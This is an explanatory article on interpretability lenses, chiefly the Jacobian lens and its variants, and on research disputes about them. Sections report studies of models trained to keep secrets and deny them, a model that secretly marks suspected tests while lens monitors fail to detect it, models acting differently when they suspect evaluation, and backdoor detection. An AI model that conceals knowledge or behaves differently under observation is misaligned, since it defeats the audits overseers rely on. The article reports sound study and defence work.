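### Secrets that a model denies

A cipher hides text that the model does write. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied knowledge that a model uses but denies having. They fine-tuned models to keep three kinds of secret:

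- A 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another version of the same model behaves as if it knows the user's gender, but denies this when asked.
- A 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding of text as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It read one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with one tool's output, and guessed the secret. For the logit lens, this output was a list of the most probable tokens at a middle layer. Other tools included sparse autoencoders and the cosine between the hidden state and the token embeddings.

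On ordinary questions, the lens tokens significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings compared with the exchange alone. Lens tokens from the model before fine-tuning did not help, except with the Base64 instruction, which that model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful signal came from the secret and not from words that would fit the question anyway. The auditor also did better with tokens than with written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, probably because the secrets were short and specific.

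Simple prompting worked better when the questions asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret might have less effect. With these methods, the auditor found the user's gender and the Base64 instruction more than 90% of the time. The lens also helped in those two settings, but less. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. Prompting did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because training had specifically suppressed the English token.

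The lens did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer them without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the hidden state at all. But to give a good hint about gold, the model has to represent gold somehow. This difference has little to do with the unembedding matrix.

The results also depend on how the researchers train the secret into the models. In an early version of the experiment, they trained the Gemma models only on conversations related to the secret. The lens and similar tools worked unrealistically well, because the training had biased the models' states towards the secret in general. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. A model that acquires a secret during longer and more varied training might encode it even less clearly.

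No experiment removed the decoded content to see whether the model stopped using its secret. The researchers added random noise to the hidden states, but this rarely revealed anything and didn't test the lens reading. The comparison with the original model shows that the lens helps an auditor, but not that the tokens it lists correspond to what later layers use. (Researchers ran further auditing tests with the Jacobian lens in 2026.) An auditor who can write the start of a model's reply has little need for the lens to find secrets like these. The lens would be more useful against a model that also resists such prompts, but Cywiński and colleagues leave the study of such models for future work.

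## The Jacobian lens and the dispute over it, 2026

The tuned lens corrects for representational drift, but it can also predict what later layers will compute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes to a hidden state would change the model's later output. They used it to argue that a small part of each hidden state carries the model's unspoken reasoning. Other researchers have since questioned how much the J-lens improves on the logit lens, and where the improvement comes from.

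### A table of slopes

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how fast each output of a function changes when we slightly change each input. In the largest GPT-2, the layers after layer 12 turn the 1,600 numbers of one hidden state into the 1,600 numbers of the final state, so their Jacobian has 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. These layers aren't linear, so the slopes differ from text to text, and the method averages them:

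1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer l and a position t.
2. Compute the slopes of the final hidden state at position t, and at every later position t′, with respect to the chosen state. Later positions matter because attention can carry a change forward.
3. Average the slopes over all positions t, all later positions t′ and 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data.

This gives one square matrix J(l) per layer. The lens output for a hidden state is

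p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one of them. In "The capital of France is", a change to the state at "France" may mostly affect the score of "Paris", while in other texts it may affect the score of "wine" or "French". The effect common to these texts should be a greater tendency to mention France.

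*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code adds up the slopes over later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text. For texts of equal length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Computing the lens takes one backward pass per dimension for each text, but it only has to be done once per model. Applying the lens then takes one extra matrix multiplication per state.

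In the toy example of representational drift, a quarter turn moved the state (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1), and the logit lens wrongly ranked "dog" first. If the remaining layers turn every state back, J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying J by (−0.5, 1) gives (1, 0.5), and "cat" ranks first again.

We can also translate the output vectors backwards instead of translating the state forwards. The matrix W_U J(l) has one row per token, and Gurnee and colleagues call each row that token's J-lens vector. In the toy example, the J-lens vector is (−1, 2) for "cat" and (−2, 1) for "dog". The dot product of the "cat" vector with the state (−0.5, 1) is 2.5, the same logit as before.

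Each layer therefore has its own map of the vocabulary. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the similarities among J-lens vectors change little within a long middle band of layers, but differ from those in the first third of the model and in the last few layers. In the first third, the vectors lie in a small share of the dimensions, and the lens output is mostly noise. The similarities stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so they don't show whether the vectors' directions change within the middle band.

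### Slopes and trained predictions

The J-lens and the tuned lens both apply a matrix to the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's final output from the state, using any correlation between the two, causal or not. The J-lens instead uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect a small change to the state would have.

Suppose one coordinate, x, of a middle state is 2 in texts about Poland and 0 in all other texts. A later neuron adds max(0, x − 1) to the score of "Warsaw", so "Warsaw" gains 1 point in texts about Poland. A linear map trained to predict this gain will add x/2, which is right for every text. The J-lens uses the neuron's average slope. The slope is 1 in texts about Poland and 0 elsewhere, so if one text in 100 is about Poland, the average is 0.01. When x is 2, the J-lens adds only 0.02 points to "Warsaw" and leaves out most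 of the 1 point that the later neuron will add.

This protection is incomplete. If half the texts were about Poland, the average slope would be 0.5, and the J-lens would add the whole point. The results therefore depend on the texts used for the average, and very common associations can still affect them. Slopes also don't capture anything that later layers add equally to every state, so the J-lens can undo a rotation but not a constant shift. The tuned lens corrects that shift with its added vector.

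Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, and that the J-lens gives interpretable output in earlier layers too. They still consider the logit lens quite useful because it shows much of the same content, though somewhat less reliably. They found the tuned lens less useful than either because, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, it tended to skip ahead to the answer, as we would expect from the example of Poland and Warsaw.

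### From spider to ant

Gurnee and colleagues also use the J-lens to replace one concept in a state with another. They measure how much of each concept's J-lens vector the state contains and swap the two amounts. The toy state (−0.5, 1) is half of the vector for "cat" and contains none of the vector for "dog". After the swap, it is half of the vector for "dog", or (−1, 0.5), and the lens ranks "dog" first. In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and the later layers then run as usual.

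When Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tested 50 prompts of this kind, using a random replacement from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement came first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

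The model can use a single vector to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Another example concerns whether models use English internally. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), so later layers evidently respond to the directions of the English words. But if the English and Chinese words share a direction for the concept and differ only in language, the swap could have worked by changing that shared direction.

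Shared directions could also provide another explanation for the swaps between facts. One example is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If four coordinates stand for French, Italian, country and capital, then "France" is (1, 0, 1, 0), "Paris" is (1, 0, 0, 1), "Italy" is (0, 1, 1, 0) and "Rome" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The step from "France" to "Italy" is (−1, 1, 0, 0), and so is the step from "Paris" to "Rome". The map from output vectors to J-lens vectors is linear, so these steps stay parallel in the J-lens vectors. A swap adds a multiple of such a step to the state. Swapping the countries would therefore change the answer directly, even if the model combined "something French" with "a capital" and never identified the country first.

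If the rival explanation were right, swapping the countries would be the same intervention as swapping the capitals, and both should work at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying each kind of swap to different ranges of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the rival explanation as a general account, although the comparison includes only trials in which the swap worked. In a replication on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, so the explanation may hold for those.

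It fits other examples poorly. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had started the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". A parallel step between "fight" and "light" would not predict the change in the word before the rhyme. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top at successively later layers, in the order of the calculation.

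### J-space

The researchers call the part of a hidden state that J-lens vectors can describe its J-space component. J-space is the set of all weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, where the weights are zero or more and k is typically no more than 25. The J-space component of a state is the point in this set closest to the state. The definition limits the number of vectors because a model has more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit the J-lens vectors could usually describe any state completely.

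With k = 1, the J-space of the toy model consists of three rays, one for each token. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" both lie in it, but their sum, (−3, 3), does not. J-space is therefore not a vector space, despite its name, as a reader points out in the discussion of *A global workspace in language models*.

To test whether this component matters more than the rest of the state, Gurnee and colleagues needed representations of concepts that did not come from the J-lens. They recorded Sonnet 4.5's state just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component, with k = 16, and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

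The researchers used these parts in a naming task. The model had to think of, say, a sport and name it. The researchers tried to replace its choice, such as soccer, with another, such as rugby, and made every change the same size. They ran a similar test on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, using vectors averaged over prompts that imply the same step. In that test, k was 25 and the J-space component carried roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

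| What the swap changes | Naming task: replacement among top five outputs | Two-step questions: matching answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space content held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The naming result follows partly from the definition of J-lens vectors. They are the directions that, on average, make the model output a word, so it isn't surprising that they work better than the remainder at making it output "rugby". The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the model never outputs the swapped concept when answering them. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into J-space.

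The remainder still affects behaviour. In a passage of Spanish text, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had no effect when the model continued the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. Viswanath, commenting on the paper, split concept vectors in the same way in a 70-billion-weight Llama model and inserted each part into its states. When the model received the non-J-space part, it denied that anyone had inserted a thought, but that part still had causal effects.

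Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position similarly harmed some tasks much more than others. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but barely reduced performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

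Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the human brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, explain that people can talk about this content, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describes "several points of close similarity" between J-space and the human workspace. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. The swaps in unspoken reasoning test more than what the model can report, but they aren't evidence either way on whether it has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

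### Where the improvement comes from

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens translates between the directions of different layers and counts effects on later words as well as the next one. An outside review that Anthropic invited points out that a version limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests. Most of the measured gain came from counting later positions.

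This makes sense for a text about Michael Jordan. At the word "Jordan", the model may already have retrieved "basketball" for later use, although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". A lens that targets only the next word is therefore unlikely to rank it highly. The gain is also weaker evidence for representational drift than it first appears, because a lens that only corrected the directions should have kept most of the gain.

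The tests may understate the value of the correction, because an intermediate concept often remains in the state until late layers, where the logit lens works well, and both lenses get credit for finding it there. The review adds that Gurnee and colleagues say the single-position version still gave visibly better output than the logit lens in earlier layers, though they judged this from examples and did not measure it.

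The beginner's replication on GPT-2 that linked the model's fixed scores to token frequency gave a much worse result for the J-lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In early layers, the median rank it gave that token was in the thousands. It also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which should have been its strength.

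The small sample probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results. Fitting the lens to 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed little, though the original used 1,000. In Anthropic's checks, ten texts worked almost as well as 1,000, and the replication on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded with 25. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text mattered more. It improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens.

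A better objection is that predicting the next token is the wrong test. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens rarely shows the model's next token until the last few layers. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) explain why agreement with the final output can be a poor guide. Over many layers, the slopes from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. Across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the averaged matrix reproduced the model's top token only 2% of the time. Yet for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it still carried "Italy" to the final layer. A few directions evidently remain consistent across texts even when the rest of the state is lost in the averaging.

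This doesn't explain the failure on later tokens. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication didn't test unspoken intermediate steps, which such small models may not handle reliably. It therefore gives good reason not to use the J-lens as a general replacement for the logit lens on GPT-2, but it provides little evidence about the claims for larger models.

One of its side results shows that scores based on ranks can mislead. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But the top five tokens were fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts.

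### Agents that give in

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the two lenses on four open models. They fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. Each model first completed a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted agents then insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The intermediate concept, Spain, never appeared in the conversation. Ni and Zou tested whether each lens ranked it among the top 100 tokens when the model gave in. The table shows the share of readings in which the lens did so, minus the share for an unrelated concept.

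| Model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Llama 3.1, the fourth model, the J-lens figure was only 0.03. The highest figure, for Qwen3.5-4B, also comes from few cases, because that model gave in on only 8% of about 670 questions.

The difference between the lenses depends partly on the cut-off at 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without it, the logit lens favoured the original concept about as much as the J-lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more in Gemma. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they also chose the layers partly because the J-lens did better there on separate development questions. Gemma provides the fairest comparison because the rule for choosing its layers did not use the logit lens. In Gemma, the two lenses did about equally well while the model kept its answer, and differed clearly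 only when it gave in.

Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer to test whether the model was only copying the concept from it. All four models, including Llama, still represented the original concept when they gave in, with J-lens figures between 0.25 and 0.43. Ni and Zou then added the concept's J-lens vector to the state. This brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the concept was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. A concept that the lens can read therefore can't always be used to steer the answer.

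### Detecting doubt and suspicion

Gurnee and colleagues suggest the J-lens as a tool for monitoring models that takes little compute. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model hadn't said it suspected a test. Removing the directions for these words exposed harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. This suggests that the suspicion influenced the model, but removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write such words, which can change the rest of its response.

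Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably the lens detects a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, they trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier hidden states, using 22 scores based on how much probability the J-lens gave to words about testing or real use, ten trained probes, and a language model that answers questions about hidden states. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

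However, the sign seems to mark exam-like questions more than suspicion in general. With no special instructions, the trained model used it on 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on none of the harmful requests from HarmBench, although the original model had voiced a suspicion of being tested on 14% of those requests. Words about testing may be a poor way to detect whether a model sees a question as exam-like. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the absence of such words in the J-lens as evidence that a model suspects nothing.

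The lens worked better for finding directions that represent uncertainty. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) subtracted the J-lens vectors of words for certainty from those of words for uncertainty. They measured how closely a model's state lined up with the resulting directions at the end of its reasoning, and multiplied this by the average uncertainty of its next-token predictions. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the product identified unreliable answers better than established methods, even after they controlled for reasoning length. Part of that success comes from the prediction uncertainty, which is measured without the lens. Adding the directions to the models' states made them hesitate on easy questions, so the directions also affect behaviour.

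### Changing how the slopes pass through the model

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the J-lens shows almost nothing in the first third of a model. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but the averaged slopes miss it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Its R-lens still averages the slopes but changes how they pass back through parts of each layer.

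Normalisation shows why this can help. Scaling the vector (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and so does scaling (6, 8). The slope in the direction of the vector itself is therefore zero, although the vector determines the result. The R-lens treats the divisor, here 5, as a constant, so the matrix turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). It applies similar rules to the feed-forward parts.

In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" after the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On tests with unspoken concepts, the R-lens found the concept among its top ten tokens more often. This advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens directions of intermediate concepts reduced accuracy more than removing their J-lens or logit-lens directions, though this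 test used only 30 questions.

These results make it unlikely that early layers are empty, but they don't prove that the model has already computed "Japan" at layer 2. The R-lens no longer measures the true effect of a small change, and the state for "sushi" may share a direction with "Japan". In that case, removing the direction would also damage the model's representation of sushi.

The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey combines a similar change with a more selective average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, it sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the slopes within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum of the eight resulting matrices. The weights are trained so that the lens shows known intermediate concepts, such as the heart in a question about the chambers of the organ that pumps blood. This brings back some dependence on training, but with only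 eight weights per layer, the lens has little capacity to learn individual facts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens and the logit lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, extracted the main directions of the change, and projected them onto the vocabulary. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens ranked words for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did within typical layers. It rarely helped when they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings, and put a word for the behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11. Computing these scores requires knowing the right word in advance, so they can be used to compare the lenses but not to detect an unknown backdoor.

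### Looped transformers

All of these variants use a single matrix to stand in for the remaining layers. Wang and Reid tested the limits of this approach in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Ouro, with 2.6 billion weights, runs its 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop on. A J-lens aimed at the model's final state showed mostly punctuation throughout the first three loops, which by itself would suggest that those loops contain little.

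For example, on the prompt about the country shaped like a boot, Ouro represented "Italy" in both its second and third loops, but the averaged matrix did not carry the concept from one to the other. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to work with the unembedding matrix. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its content into a form close to output tokens, and that the next loop re-encodes it in a nonlinear way that no single matrix can reproduce.

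Huginn, another looped model, has no such requirement between repetitions of its four-layer block, which ran 16 times in these experiments. Its content persisted through all 16 repetitions, but the J-lens could track it across only about two. An early layer may therefore contain a concept even when the J-lens shows nothing there, and one way to check is to aim the lens at a nearer layer.
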